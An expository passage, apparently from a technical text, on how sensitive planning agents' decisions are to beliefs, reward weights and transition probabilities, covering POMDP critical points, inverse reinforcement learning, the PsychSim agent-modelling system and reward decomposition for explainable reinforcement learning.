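An agent that follows the reading says "dangerous" after an alarm and "safe" after silence. In a dangerous building, the sensor sounds 95% of the time, leading to a warning worth −1.9, and stays silent 5% of the time, leading to a loss of 10. Including the scan's −0.1, the expected value is −1.805 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −2.405. In a harmless building, the only losses come from the 5% chance of a needless warning and the scan, so the expected value is −0.045 − 0.1 = −0.145.

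Each of the last three plans is worse in both states than one of the first two, so no belief could make it best, and three lines remain. The "safe" and "dangerous" lines cross at p = 0.1, but the scanning line now passes well above that point. It crosses the "safe" line at p = 0.145/7.74, or about 0.019, and the "dangerous" line at p = 0.755/1.26, or about 0.60. At p = 0.5 the scout should scan, because scanning is worth −1.275 and an immediate warning is worth −1.4.

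The robot's belief, sensor and goals are unchanged, so the extra option alone has replaced one critical point with two and changed the choice. It has also created a critical point for q, the chance that the teammate heeds a warning, which had none before. At p = 0.5, an immediate warning is worth 4q − 5 and a scan is worth 4.25q − 5.1, so they tie at q = 0.4. If q were lower than that, the robot would warn immediately, because scanning helps by sparing the teammate needless warnings, and a teammate who mostly ignores warnings loses little time to them.

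An option can also never be the best choice, whatever the value of p. Barring the door, which has a fixed value of −2, would add a flat line that lies below the line for "dangerous" at every p when q is 0.9. If scanning carried a penalty of 0.8, its line would lie above "dangerous" only at very low p and above "safe" only when p exceeds about 0.11. These ranges don't overlap, so scanning would never be the best choice, even though no single alternative is better at every p.

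### Horizons

Now suppose the scout may take up to two more readings. One plan is to scan, warn at once if the alarm sounds, and scan again if it doesn't. Another is to scan, declare the building safe if the alarm stays silent, and scan again if it sounds. Each plan is best for some beliefs.

| Further scans allowed | Declares "safe" | Scans | Declares "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | below 0.1 | | above 0.1 |
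| One | below 0.019 | 0.019 to 0.60 | above 0.60 |
| Up to two | below 0.015 | 0.015 to 0.83 | above 0.83 |

A scout with a belief of 0.7 would therefore give its warning if it looked one scan ahead but hold back if it looked two ahead. The critical value of q at p = 0.5 also falls, from 0.4 to 0.34. Looking more scans ahead would continue to widen the middle region, but not beyond p = 8/9. Even a perfect reading saves at most 0.9 units, and only if the building is harmless, so above that belief the expected saving is less than the scan's penalty of 0.1.

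In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, the horizon affects how sure an agent must be before it opens one of two doors, and at some horizons no belief is enough. A tiger is behind one door and a reward is behind the other. Opening the door with the reward gives 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1 and identifies the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger is placed at random again. With one step left, the agent should listen if its belief that the tiger is on the left is between 0.10 and 0.90, and otherwise open a door. With two steps left, it should listen whatever it believes, because opening a door first would leave it not knowing where the tiger is for the final step. It should also listen first with three steps left, whatever it believes. With four or more, opening a door is again the best first action for some beliefs.

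A critical point therefore depends on the available options and the planning horizon, and a report of one should state both. For example, a scout robot that must speak now would change its decision at 10%, but that threshold doesn't hold if the robot can scan.

### When a kink is not a flip

With up to two scans allowed, the interval in which the scout scans contains three regions with different plans, meeting at about 0.07 and 0.27. Crossing either boundary changes what the scout will do after the first scan but not whether it scans. The tiger problem with two steps left has five such regions, and all five plans start with listening. To find where the current action changes, we have to keep crossing boundaries until we reach a plan with a different first action.

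An action can be best on several separate regions, even though each plan is best on a single unbroken one. Suppose the scout has one scan available and must go to its teammate before declaring anything. The trip doesn't reduce its reward, but the scout can't scan once it leaves. Its first choice is then between going and scanning, and going is best both below 0.019 and above 0.60.

The straight-line formula can miss a flip when the best rival plan changes with p. At p = 0.05 the scout scans, and the best plan that begins with going is to go and say "safe". The margin over that plan is 7.74p − 0.145, which grows as p rises, so the formula gives no flip above 0.05. But beyond p = 0.1 the best plan that begins with going is to go and say "dangerous". The margin then starts to fall, and the choice flips at 0.60. Treating every plan as a separate rival avoids this error, because each comparison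 is then between two straight lines.

### Regions of reward weights

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every situation, and a fixed policy's expected value is also linear in the reward weights. Each policy has a list φ of expected totals, one per reward component, where each total is the component's discounted sum over time, averaged over everything that might happen. Since the reward at each step is a weighted sum of the components, the policy's value is the dot product w·φ, where w is the list of weights. This is linear in w because changing the weights doesn't change what happens under a fixed policy, so φ stays the same.

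One policy is at least as good as another when w·(φ − φ′) ≥ 0, and it is optimal when this holds against every other policy. These inequalities are linear in w, so the weight vectors that satisfy them all form a convex set. If a policy is optimal under two weight vectors, it is therefore also optimal under any mixture of them.

The totals below are for the scout at p = 0.5, with one scan available and scanning counted as time spent. The health weight is 1, and r is the weight on time relative to health.

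| Plan | Health total | Time total | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare "dangerous" | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.5 − 0.9r |
| Scan, then follow the reading | −0.725 | −0.55 | −0.725 − 0.55r |
| Declare "safe" | −5 | 0 | −5 |

The scout warns immediately when r is below 0.64, scans when r is between 0.64 and about 7.8, and declares the building safe above that. Without the option to scan, its choice changed only at r = 5. Its current ratio of 1 is now fairly close to a boundary, and cutting the weight on time by more than 36% would make it warn immediately instead of scanning.

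The resemblance between weights and beliefs is exact in one direction, because a problem with weighted goals can be translated into a problem with uncertain beliefs. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a translation that White and Kim devised in 1980. It assumes that only one of the agent's goals is the true one, and that the agent doesn't know which and will never receive any evidence about it. The agent's probability for each goal then serves as that goal's weight. Over a finite horizon, solving this POMDP for every belief solves the original problem for every set of weights.

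Over long horizons, piecewise linearity is easier to guarantee in the weights than in beliefs. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper, proves that the optimal value of a discounted problem is piecewise linear and convex in the weights. With finitely many states and actions, the agent needs only policies that choose one fixed action in each state, and there are finitely many of those. For beliefs, Kaelbling and colleagues note that the infinite-horizon value stays convex but may have infinitely many facets. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* identifies a class of policies, called finitely transient, whose value is piecewise linear. The tiger problem has an optimal policy of this kind, which is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other. If hearing is right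 only 65% of the time, the difference must be five.

Some policies are not optimal under any weights. Suppose three actions earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two goals, with weights that add up to 1. The third action is always worth 1, while the better of the other two is worth at least 1.5. A person might still prefer the balanced option, like the survey's mine owner who wants some of each mineral to appease different clients. No weights would reproduce that preference. An analysis of the weights would correctly show no critical point for the balanced option, but only because the goals are combined in a weighted sum.

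### The same inequalities, read backwards

Sensitivity analysis starts from known weights and looks for the edge of the region where the choice stays the same. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from observed behaviour and looks for the region, in order to infer what the agent wants. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterise all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. When rewards depend only on the state, the condition, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* also sets out, is

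(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

R is the list of rewards, one per state. P* is the table of transition probabilities under the observed policy, Pₐ is the table for taking action a in every state, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP*)⁻¹R is the value of each state to an agent that follows the policy forever. The expression compares the expected value of the next state under the policy's action with its expected value under a. The policy is optimal if taking a different action once, then returning to the policy, never increases expected value. The inequalities are linear in R, so the values of R that satisfy them form a convex region.

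That region is usually large, a problem Ng and Russell call degeneracy. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies every inequality, since it makes all policies equally good. When the region is large, the choice is robust to errors in the weights, but it is also poor evidence of what the weights are. An observer who saw the scout scan, and who knew its belief and its model of the teammate, could conclude only that r lies between 0.64 and 7.8.

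Later work uses the same geometry with looser assumptions. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) allows the observed expert to fall short of the optimum by up to ε, which moves each boundary outwards. With the health weight fixed at 1 and an ε of 0.1, the scout's interval would widen to between 0.36 and 8.0. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) fixes the scale by making the rewards add up to 1 and describes the region as a polytope, a shape with flat sides. However, *Reward Compatibility* (2025) shows that nobody can estimate the full region efficiently when there are very many states, even in models with a convenient linear structure.

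### How far rewards can be wrong in a long-running problem

Checking whether a policy is optimal in a problem with no fixed end takes far fewer comparisons than there are alternative policies, because a policy is optimal if no single departure from it, in any state, is an improvement. Tan and Hartman (2011) use this test in *Sensitivity Analysis in Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Reward Parameters*. For each departure, they compute c, the expected loss from departing once and then returning to the policy, and b, the change in this loss per unit of proportional error ρ in a parameter. The policy stays optimal while c + bρ ≥ 0 for every departure, so each departure with b ≠ 0 starts or stops being an improvement at ρ = −c/b.

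In their example, a shop sells an item for $150 and can store up to three of them. Demand in each period is zero, one or two units with equal probability. The shop estimates that placing an order costs $40 and that a backlog, when a customer has to wait, costs $100, but both estimates are uncertain. The best policy is to restock to three whenever fewer than two are left. Although there are 54 possible policies, there are only seven departures from the best one to check.

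The policy remains best if the ordering cost is between 46% lower and 4% higher than the estimate. Below that range, the shop should place smaller orders, and above it, the shop should wait when it has one unit left. The backlog penalty can rise without limit or fall by up to 3% without changing the best policy. When both estimates may be wrong at once, the safe margin of error is 0.85/(19.6 + 30), or 1.7%, which Tan and Hartman round to 2%.

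These tolerances are small because the options are almost equally good. The 0.85 in that fraction is c, in dollars, so with one unit left, skipping an order once costs the shop only 85 cents of an expected $858.50.

The tolerance falls to about 0.9% if the costs can be wrong by different amounts in different periods. Skipping an order saves the ordering cost now but makes a later order more likely, so the effects of an error in that cost partly cancel if the error is the same in every period, but not if the cost is higher than expected today and lower later. An analysis that assumes a constant error can therefore overstate how robust a policy is.

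### Why transition probabilities are harder

A plan's value is a sum in which each term multiplies one reward by one initial belief, and can also include several transition probabilities multiplied together. This is because, as Boutilier and colleagues set out, the agent predicts the state several steps ahead by multiplying its belief by one table of transition probabilities per step.

Suppose a mission earns 10 units only if the teammate heeds three warnings in a row, each with probability q, while calling it off earns a certain 5. The mission is worth 10q³, which is 7.29 at q = 0.9. The best choice changes at q = 0.794, where the mission's value falls to 5, but the straight-line formula, using the slope at 0.9, gives 0.806. The error is small here and grows with the number of warnings. If each warning has its own probability, the value is linear in any one of them but not in all three together,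 and the regions where each choice is best may not be convex, as happened when the scout's belief and health weight varied together.

In discounted problems with no fixed end, the probabilities appear in ratios. A policy's value is (I − γP)⁻¹r, and inverting a matrix involves dividing by its determinant. Suppose the scout repeats its warning until the teammate acknowledges it, at a cost of 1 unit per attempt, with a discount factor of 0.9. The value v satisfies v = −1 + 0.9(1 − q)v, which gives

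v = −1 / (1 − 0.9(1 − q))

At q = 0.9 this is −1.10, so repeating the warning beats barring the door, which is worth −2. The choice actually flips at q = 0.44. The straight-line formula puts the flip at 0.07, because the value changes little with q when the teammate is attentive and drops steeply when the teammate is not. An analyst who relied on the local slope would greatly overestimate how far q can fall before the choice changes. In this case we can find the exact flip by multiplying by the denominator and solving a linear equation, as with Bayes' rule. When the uncertain probability affects transitions from several states, the equation is generally a polynomial of higher degree.

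Sensor error rates can cause the same trouble. The scout's false-alarm rate affects both its belief after the first alarm and its forecast of the second reading, so the margin between scanning and warning is quadratic in that rate. Without the option to scan, the rate had to rise from 5% to 45% to change the decision. With that option, the scout warns at once if the rate is below 3.3%, scans if it is between 3.3% and 60%, and declares the building safe if it is higher. The nearest threshold is now less than 2 percentage points below the current rate, instead of 40 points above it.

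When many probabilities vary together, the linear programme for finding the smallest change that flips the decision becomes multilinear, with products of variables. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho need such programmes in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences* (2010) to compare strategies whose probabilities are known only to lie in certain sets. The underlying inference problem is very hard in general.

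Another approach is to bound how much reward the agent loses by using wrong probabilities, rather than find where its choice changes. Mastin and Jaillet (2012), in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, consider an agent that computes its policy from estimated probabilities and then acts in a world with different ones. At each step, the estimates misplace at most a fraction k of the total probability. If no reward exceeds R, the agent loses at most kRT(T + 1) over T steps. This bound grows roughly with the square of T because a misplaced probability at one step can lose the agent all the reward still to come, and such errors can happen at every step. With k at 1% and ten steps, the bound is about a tenth of the most the agent could collect. An error in the rewards themselves would cause a loss proportional to T. With a discount factor α and no fixed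 end, the bound is 2Rαk/(1 − α)², which grows quickly as α approaches 1. These bounds describe the worst case, and a typical error may cause a much smaller loss.

### What exact solutions cost, and what approximations lose

A complete set of alpha-vectors would give every critical point for the belief, but there can be too many plans to evaluate them all. *Making Complex Decisions* gives an example with two states, two actions and two observations that has 2²⁵⁵ different eight-step plans, or about 6 × 10⁷⁶. Only 144 of them are best for at least one belief. At every step, exact algorithms therefore discard plans that aren't best for any belief and build longer plans only from those that remain.

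To test a plan, the algorithm solves a linear programme to find the belief at which the plan beats all the others by the largest margin. If that margin isn't positive, the plan can be discarded. But with n surviving plans, |A| actions and |E| observations, each round can still generate |A| × n^|E| candidates, which can be a very large number. The witness algorithm of Kaelbling and colleagues avoids generating them all by searching for beliefs where the best plan is missing from its current set, then adding that plan. Even so, the general problem is PSPACE-hard, so it is believed to have no efficient solution. In *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Hauskrecht (2000) considers exact methods practical only for very simple problems.

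*Point-based* planners save work by keeping the best plan only for a selection of beliefs. The plans they keep can be good enough for acting but still give the wrong critical points. A planner that sampled the scout's belief only at 0 and 1 would keep "safe" and "dangerous", report a flip at 0.1 and miss the region where scanning is best. Adding a sample at 0.5 would recover that region. The stored plans' values may be exact, but a missing plan makes the upper surface too low wherever that plan would be best, so the critical points near there are unreliable.

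Lookahead planners, like the scout in the full game, plan only for their current belief. They return one value per action, without the line that shows how this value varies with belief or the boundaries where the best action changes. An analyst can recover a line by evaluating the plan behind each action in every possible state, but the best plan for an action may change as the belief changes. The chosen action may then remain best through a larger change in belief than its line suggests, or the contrast action may become better after a smaller one. It is safer to rerun the planner at other beliefs and locate each change of action by binary search, though widely spaced beliefs can miss an action that is best only in a narrow range.

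## PsychSim: an agent model built from piecewise-linear functions

If people may write a model only in certain forms, software can keep the formula behind each value as well as the value itself. Those formulas can then be used to find the critical points that a lookahead planner's output doesn't show. David Pynadath and Stacy Marsella of the University of Southern California took this approach in PsychSim, the program that runs the scout robot. They built it to simulate how people influence one another, so each agent has beliefs about the goals and beliefs of other agents as well as about the physical world. In *Fitting and Compilation of Multiagent Models through Piecewise Linear Functions* (2004), they proposed piecewise-linear functions for both the probabilities and the utilities in such models. They wanted to reduce the computation needed for expected values and to answer the common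 question of where a model's numbers come from.

### Features, goals and trees

PsychSim represents a state of the world as a vector with one number for each state feature. According to the software's manual, PsychSim (2022), a feature lies between −1 and 1 by default. It can also be a whole number, a yes-or-no value or an item from a list, which the software stores as a number. The agent's belief is a probability distribution over these vectors.

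A second vector holds the reward weights, called goal weights in PsychSim. A feature has a positive weight if the agent aims to maximise it and a negative weight if the agent aims to minimise it. The reward is the weighted sum of the features.

Actions change the features through decision trees. Each branch tests a linear condition, such as whether a weighted sum of features exceeds a threshold, and each leaf holds a matrix that turns the old feature vector into the new one. For example, in Marsella, Pynadath and Read's (2004) simulation of school bullying in *PsychSim*, the effect of violence on a child's power depends on the two children's relative power. A branch can express this by testing whether the bully's power minus the victim's is above zero.

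According to the reference pages for the PsychSim code, the matrices in the leaves can multiply a feature by a number, set it to a constant, or set it to a percentage of another feature plus a fixed amount. A matrix can only multiply the vector's entries by fixed numbers and add the results, so adding a fixed amount requires an extra entry, called the constant, that always equals 1.

### Deriving the margin

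Write the scout's feature vector as (teammate's health, time spent, danger, 1), where danger is 1 if the building is dangerous and 0 if it isn't. Averaged over whether the teammate listens, the two declarations have these effects:

| New value of | After "dangerous" | After "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Health | health − 1 × danger | health − 10 × danger |
| Time spent | time spent + 0.9 | time spent |
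| Danger | danger | danger |

Each cell is one row of a matrix. The health row for "dangerous", for example, is (1, 0, −1, 0). Call the matrix of the chosen action T_a and that of the contrast action T_c. Let b be the vector of expected feature values, so that the entry for danger is p, and let w be the vector of weights, here (1, −1, 0, 0). As long as every possible world follows the same branches, the expected value of an action is w·T_a b, because the average of a linear function is the function of the average. Subtracting the same expression for the contrast action gives the margin:

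margin = w·(T_a − T_c)b

The only nonzero entries of T_a − T_c are a 9 that connects danger to health and a 0.9 that connects the constant to time spent. With p at 0.5, the sum is 1 × 9 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.9 × 1 = 3.6, the same margin as before.

| | Through danger | Through the constant | Total for the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, weight 1 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Time spent, weight −1 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
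| Total for the feature | 4.5 | −0.9 | 3.6 |

The row totals show how much each goal contributes to the choice, and the column totals show how much each feature does. Dividing a row total by the goal's current weight, or a column total by the feature's current value, gives the slope needed to find a critical point. The slopes are 9 for danger and 4.5 for the weight on health, which give the same critical points as before, a belief of 10% and a health weight of 0.2.

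The teammate's current health and the time already spent have no columns in the table because their contributions are zero. For example, raising current health by one unit raises the value of both declarations by one unit, so the margin does not change.

The contributions depend on how the modeller codes the features. Suppose danger ran from −1 to 1, as PsychSim's default range would suggest. A belief of 50% would then give an expected value of 0, so danger would contribute nothing and the constant would contribute all 3.6. The critical point would be at −0.8 on the new scale, which still corresponds to a belief of 10%. Critical points are therefore safer than contributions for judging which feature a decision depends on.

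### Two ways to flip

The formula for the margin holds only within one *piece*, the set of feature values that lead to the same leaves. Inside a piece, the choice flips where the margin reaches zero. The choice can also flip when an input crosses a branch condition, because a different matrix then applies.

Suppose the scout can again bar the door, which has a fixed value of −2, and the teammate's trust in the scout is a feature from 0 to 1. If trust is above 0.4, the teammate heeds a warning with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.3. Trust is now 0.6. At p = 0.5, a warning is worth −1.4, which is 0.6 more than barring the door. Small changes in trust don't alter either value. But if trust falls to 0.4, a warning is worth −3.8, so the scout bars the door instead.

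The slope of the margin with respect to trust is zero on both sides of the threshold, so a method that relied on slopes would report that trust was irrelevant. The margin also jumps from 0.6 to −1.8 without passing through zero. This couldn't happen on the surface formed by alpha-vectors in the last section, where neighbouring pieces always meet. A search for flips in PsychSim therefore has to do two things along each input:

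- Solve for a zero margin in each piece, and discard the solution if it lies outside that piece.
- Compare the margins on the two sides of each branch condition, and record a flip if their signs differ.

If the robot is unsure of its teammate's trust, some of the worlds it considers possible take one branch and some take the other, so the software has to compute the margin in each world and average the results. Let s be the robot's probability that trust is above 0.4, and suppose trust is unrelated to danger. The chance of being heeded is then 0.3 + 0.6s, and the choice flips at s = 0.75. The margin changes linearly with s because a plan's expected value is linear in probabilities, even when it jumps as the features change.

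Longer plans keep the same form. If the action's matrix is T_a and the next step's is T₂, the reward over the two steps is w·(T_a + T₂T_a)b, which is linear in the weights and in the features. A branch condition at the second step is also linear in the current features, because it tests a weighted sum of the features that T_a produces from them. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. If each step has a tree with four leaves, five steps can have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations of leaves, before we count the actions that the agent and the others might take. A planner can ignore the combinations that its current belief rules out, but the nearest flip may be in one of them.

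### Finding goals that reproduce behaviour

The PsychSim manual describes the model as giving up some expressive power for readability and, more importantly, invertibility. *Invertibility* here means that software can work back from an observed choice to goal weights that would produce it, as in inverse reinforcement learning. Pynadath and Marsella's 2004 work included an algorithm that generates a reward function under which the agent would choose a given sequence of actions.

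*Thespian* (Si, Marsella and Pynadath, 2005) describes a version for interactive drama, in which a person plays one character and software agents play the rest. An author writes a script, and the algorithm goes through it action by action, updating the state of the story. Whenever the character it is fitting acts, the algorithm simulates that character's lookahead for every available action and adds a constraint that the scripted action must score at least as high as each alternative. Constraints from several scripts can be combined. The algorithm fits one character's goals at a time and keeps the other characters' goals fixed.

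With the beliefs and effects fixed, each constraint is a linear inequality in the weights. Let r again be the scout robot's weight on time relative to health. If the robot says "dangerous" at p = 0.5, r is at most 5, and if it says "safe" at p = 0.05, r is at least 0.5. Saying "dangerous" at p = 0.2 would lower the upper limit to 2. If the robot then said "safe" at p = 0.3, r would have to be at least 3, so no weights could explain all four declarations. That would mean that either the robot isn't maximising these goals or the observer is wrong about its beliefs or options.

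In Thespian, many sets of weights usually fit, and the software picks one by a rule of thumb or lets the author choose. Sometimes none fits, and the author has to change the script or the model of the story's world. A long lookahead can further complicate the fitting, because one action can be best in several separate regions of weights, just as it can for beliefs.

Si and colleagues tried the method on a game that teaches soldiers a foreign language and local manners. The player is an American sergeant who enters a café and asks for the town's leader. An old man there is helpful, but a young man may accuse the sergeant of working for the CIA. Both characters have the same three goals, and fitting the script gave them these weights:

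| Character | Safety | Following social norms | Being likable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old man | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Young man | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Safety makes up 45% of the old man's total goal weight and 91% of the young man's. The authors judged that both characters still acted in keeping with their personalities when the sergeant's behaviour ranged from very rude to overly polite. This is evidence that the fitted goals carry over to unscripted situations. Other weights would have reproduced the script equally well, however, so the result doesn't show that 91% is the right figure.

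A test with a Grimm fairy tale shows why goals alone may not explain a choice. In the story, a fisherman's greedy wife keeps asking for more from an enchanted fish. Si and colleagues replaced her goals with those of her husband, who mainly wants to be loved, and were surprised that she kept asking. She no longer cared about the fish's gifts, but in the model, having a request accepted made a character feel more loved, and she believed that her husband would always accept. To stop her, they had to change the model so that her self-esteem fell when he went to the fish for her.

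### The school bully

Marsella and colleagues used PsychSim to ask when a teacher's threat of punishment would stop a bully. The agents are the bully, his victim, a group of onlookers and the teacher. The bully has two incentives to attack. He wants to gain power, by strengthening himself and weakening his victim, and he wants the onlookers to laugh. He predicts how the others would react by simulating them, using his own beliefs about their goals.

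They reported three outcomes. The last column gives margins from a simplified version with made-up numbers.

| The teacher threatens to punish | The bully cares about | The bully | Margin for attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bully | Power and popularity equally | Attacks | 0.25 |
| The whole class | Power and popularity equally | Holds back | −0.10 |
| The whole class | Mainly power | Attacks | 0.08 |

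If the bully puts weight w on power and 1 − w on popularity, his margin for attacking is linear in w. When the teacher threatens to punish the whole class, the margin is negative if the weights are equal and positive if power counts for more. The margin therefore increases with w, so even without numbers we know it is positive at w = 1, where only power counts, and negative at w = 0, where only popularity counts. This bully expects an attack to advance his power goal even if the teacher punishes everyone, so only the loss of popularity can deter him.

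Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an attack brings the bully 0.5 units of power and 0.3 of popularity. Punishment takes away 0.3 units of power, and if it falls on the whole class it also takes away 0.7 of popularity. With equal weights, the margin under the class threat is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.1. The margin reaches zero when w, the weight on power, is 2/3, so a bully with a higher w will attack anyway. A class punishment that took away more than 0.5 units of power would deter him at any w.

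The bully also has to believe the threat. Let c be the probability he assigns to the teacher carrying it out. With equal weights, his margin under the class threat is 0.4 − 0.5c, so the threat works only if c is above 0.8. If the teacher threatens only him, the margin is 0.4 − 0.15c, which stays positive even when c is 1, so making that threat more believable would not stop him. For the bully who puts 0.8 of his weight on power, neither threat works at any c. Whether this belief matters therefore depends on the bully's goals and on whom the teacher threatens.

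Marsella and colleagues changed only the weights and the threat in their example. They note that other variables, including the credibility of threats and the children's relative power, could change the outcome. The simulation shows how such a bully would reason, but it doesn't establish that punishing a whole class deters real bullies.

### Which beliefs about the teacher matter?

A bully who knew the teacher's goals in full could predict her punishments exactly, but most of the details would never change what he did. *Minimal Mental Models* (Pynadath and Marsella, 2007) measures how many distinctions between teachers he needs to make. The teacher's goals are weights on the power of three students: the bully, the victim and an onlooker. The weights are multiples of 0.1 that add up to 1, so there are 66 possible teachers. The bully's goals, weighted the same way, are his own power, the onlooker's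 approval and hurting the victim, so there are also 66 possible bullies.

In the first of three methods, the bully works out how each teacher would respond to the students' behaviour and adds a teacher to his list only if that teacher would respond differently from those already on it. A teacher can do nothing, or can scold or punish the bully, the onlooker or the whole class. That makes 7 responses to each of 4 combinations of student behaviour, or 7⁴ = 2,401 possible policies. Yet every bully needed to distinguish only 4 or 5 kinds of teacher, and only 8 policies appeared across all 4,356 pairings.

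The second method keeps a teacher only if mistaking her for one already on the list would lower the bully's expected value. This reduced the list to 2 to 4 teachers. A bully who cares only about hurting the victim needs to know whether the teacher would punish the onlooker, because the onlooker's laughter also hurts the victim. Whether she would punish the bully himself makes no difference to him.

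A third method also ignores distinctions between models of the teacher when doing so lowers the bully's expected value by no more than a set amount. With a limit of 10%, 7 of the 66 bullies needed only one model. One bully needed four models at 25%, and 14 needed more than one even at 100%, because using the wrong model could make their expected value negative.

These methods measure decision sensitivity for a whole set of beliefs at once, including how much expected value a wrong choice loses. However, the list from the second method may not be minimal, although Pynadath and Marsella describe it that way. The test isn't symmetrical, so mistaking teacher A for B may harm the bully even when mistaking B for A doesn't. If A is added to the list after B, B may become unnecessary, but the algorithm never removes it. The length of the list can therefore depend on the order in which the bully considers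 the teachers.

### Highlights in the reasoning tree

PsychSim's developers first needed to explain agents' behaviour to the people who built the simulations. If an agent behaves oddly, a modeller has to find out whether a belief, a weight or an effect is wrong. Marsella and colleagues describe a database that stores the agents' reasoning and their expectations of one another. The system uses rules to search this database, explain the results in terms of motives and report whether an agent's expectations turned out to be wrong. It also reports which inputs the results are sensitive to and suggests scenario changes that might be interesting to try.

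The piecewise-linear structure also lets the interface highlight points that may interest the user on the expandable tree described earlier. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a highlight marks the belief to which the decision is most sensitive and shows how the time saved along a route outweighs the added threat. For the scout, it would mark the belief about danger, and the user could go straight to the branches where the teammate enters without gear. Before the experiments on trust in PsychSim robots, there was only anecdotal evidence that such highlights were useful.

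A highlight can also draw attention away from the real cause. In the trust-threshold example, a ranking by slope would put trust last, even though a 0.2 fall in trust would change the scout's choice. The user would find the branch condition only by expanding the part of the tree that contains it.

### What the linear structure leaves out

Once the scout could bar the door, one of its most important inputs was q, the chance that the teammate listens. In the matrix version, q is part of the effects, where 10 × (1 − q) became the 1 in "health − 1 × danger", so an analysis that covers only features and goals would leave it out. Making q a feature wouldn't help, because the loss of health would then contain q times danger, and a linear leaf can't multiply two features. The modeller can use a branch to switch between a few fixed values of q, as the trust threshold did, but this replaces a gradual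 change with a jump.

Curves raise a similar problem. Suppose the scout knows the chemical's concentration x, which ranges from 0 to 1, and the harm is 10x². Warning is worthwhile when the harm exceeds 1, so the true critical point is about x = 0.32. If the modeller replaces the curve with two straight pieces that meet at x = 0.5, the critical point moves to 0.2. With four pieces of equal width, it is 0.3. More pieces bring it closer to the true value, but each piece adds a leaf to the tree, and the leaves multiply at every step of the lookahead.

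The reward is limited too, because a fixed weight on a feature makes each extra unit worth the same. A teammate's last unit of health counts no more than the first. Branches could give different weights to different ranges, but they would add the same complexity. Marsella and colleagues also note that the goals in their model concern the true state of the world. A bully who wants others to think he is powerful, whether or not he is, would need a goal that refers to other agents' beliefs. They consider this an easy extension.

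Later work with survey data shows that a model may contain many assumptions before anyone analyses it. In *Semi-Automated Construction of Decision-Theoretic Models of Human Behavior*, Pynadath, Rosoff and John (2016) modelled how Seattle residents would respond to a hypothetical anthrax attack. They took the reward weights directly from people's rankings of their objectives, giving the first a weight of 5, the second 4, and so on. An algorithm then searched over possible effects of actions for models that matched what people said they would do, and kept several to cover different kinds of people.

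A ranking gives only an order, so the modellers themselves chose to count a person's first objective 2.5 times as much as the fourth. They also made every objective a yes-or-no feature, which they call "a gross oversimplification" for survival, because the model doesn't distinguish dying of anthrax from catching it and recovering. And they assumed that the effects of different actions on a feature add up. Varying the weights would show whether a simulated resident's decision to leave the city depends on the 2.5-to-1 ratio, but not what the resident would do if the model distinguished illness from death.

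## Which goals drove the choice: splitting the margin into reward components

In PsychSim's matrices, the scout's margin of 3.6 was the sum of +4.5 from health and −0.9 from time. An agent that learned its values by trial and error has no such matrices, but we can still split its margin by goal if its reward is a weighted sum of components. This technique, *reward decomposition*, is the usual way to explain an action by the rewards the agent expects from it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists ten methods that give this kind of explanation from the literature up to 2024, and eight of them use reward decomposition.

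Each component gets an expected value of its own. Let Q_c(s, a) be the total of component c that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. (For the scout, which can't see the state, its belief takes the place of s.) As with the value of a whole policy, the ordinary expected value is a weighted sum:

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₙQₙ(s, a)

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The components must combine linearly, but each can be any function of the state and action.

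A component's *contribution* to the margin is its weighted value under the chosen action minus its weighted value under the contrast action.

| | "Dangerous" | "Safe" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | −0.5 | −5 | +4.5 |
| Time | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Total | −1.4 | −5 | +3.6 |

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) calls the last column a *reward difference explanation* and draws it as a bar chart. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) extends the method by dividing each component's value among the steps at which the agent expects to receive it. For example, if the scout scans first at p = 0.5, its expected time loss of 0.55 consists of 0.1 now for the scan and 0.45 later for the gear.

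### One policy for every component

The component values add up correctly only if they all assume the same future behaviour. An earlier learning method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), instead learns the value of each component under the policy that would be best for that component alone. The resulting totals can be higher than any single policy could achieve.

Suppose the scout has one scan available and its belief in danger is 0.7. After the scan, an agent that cared only about health would warn whatever the reading, for a health total of −0.7. An agent that cared only about time would say "safe" whatever the reading, for a time total of −0.1. Adding these totals values scanning at −0.8, which is better than the −1.6 for warning immediately. But the scout can't achieve both totals, because they require different actions after the scan. The best plan that starts with a scan is to warn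 whatever the reading. That plan is worth −1.7, so the scout should warn immediately.

Juozapaitis and colleagues saw the same failure in a small grid game with gold, treasure, a monster and cliffs. In the cell just below the treasure, an HRA agent kept moving into a wall until the episode ended. Collecting the treasure would have ended the episode at once, so the gold component predicted that any other move would leave time to fetch gold, while the treasure component still predicted that the agent would collect the treasure. The error was visible in the separate component values, because the pointless moves had a large gold value that they should not have had.

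Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid the problem by first finding the next action a⁺ with the highest total over all components. They then move every component's value towards

r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)

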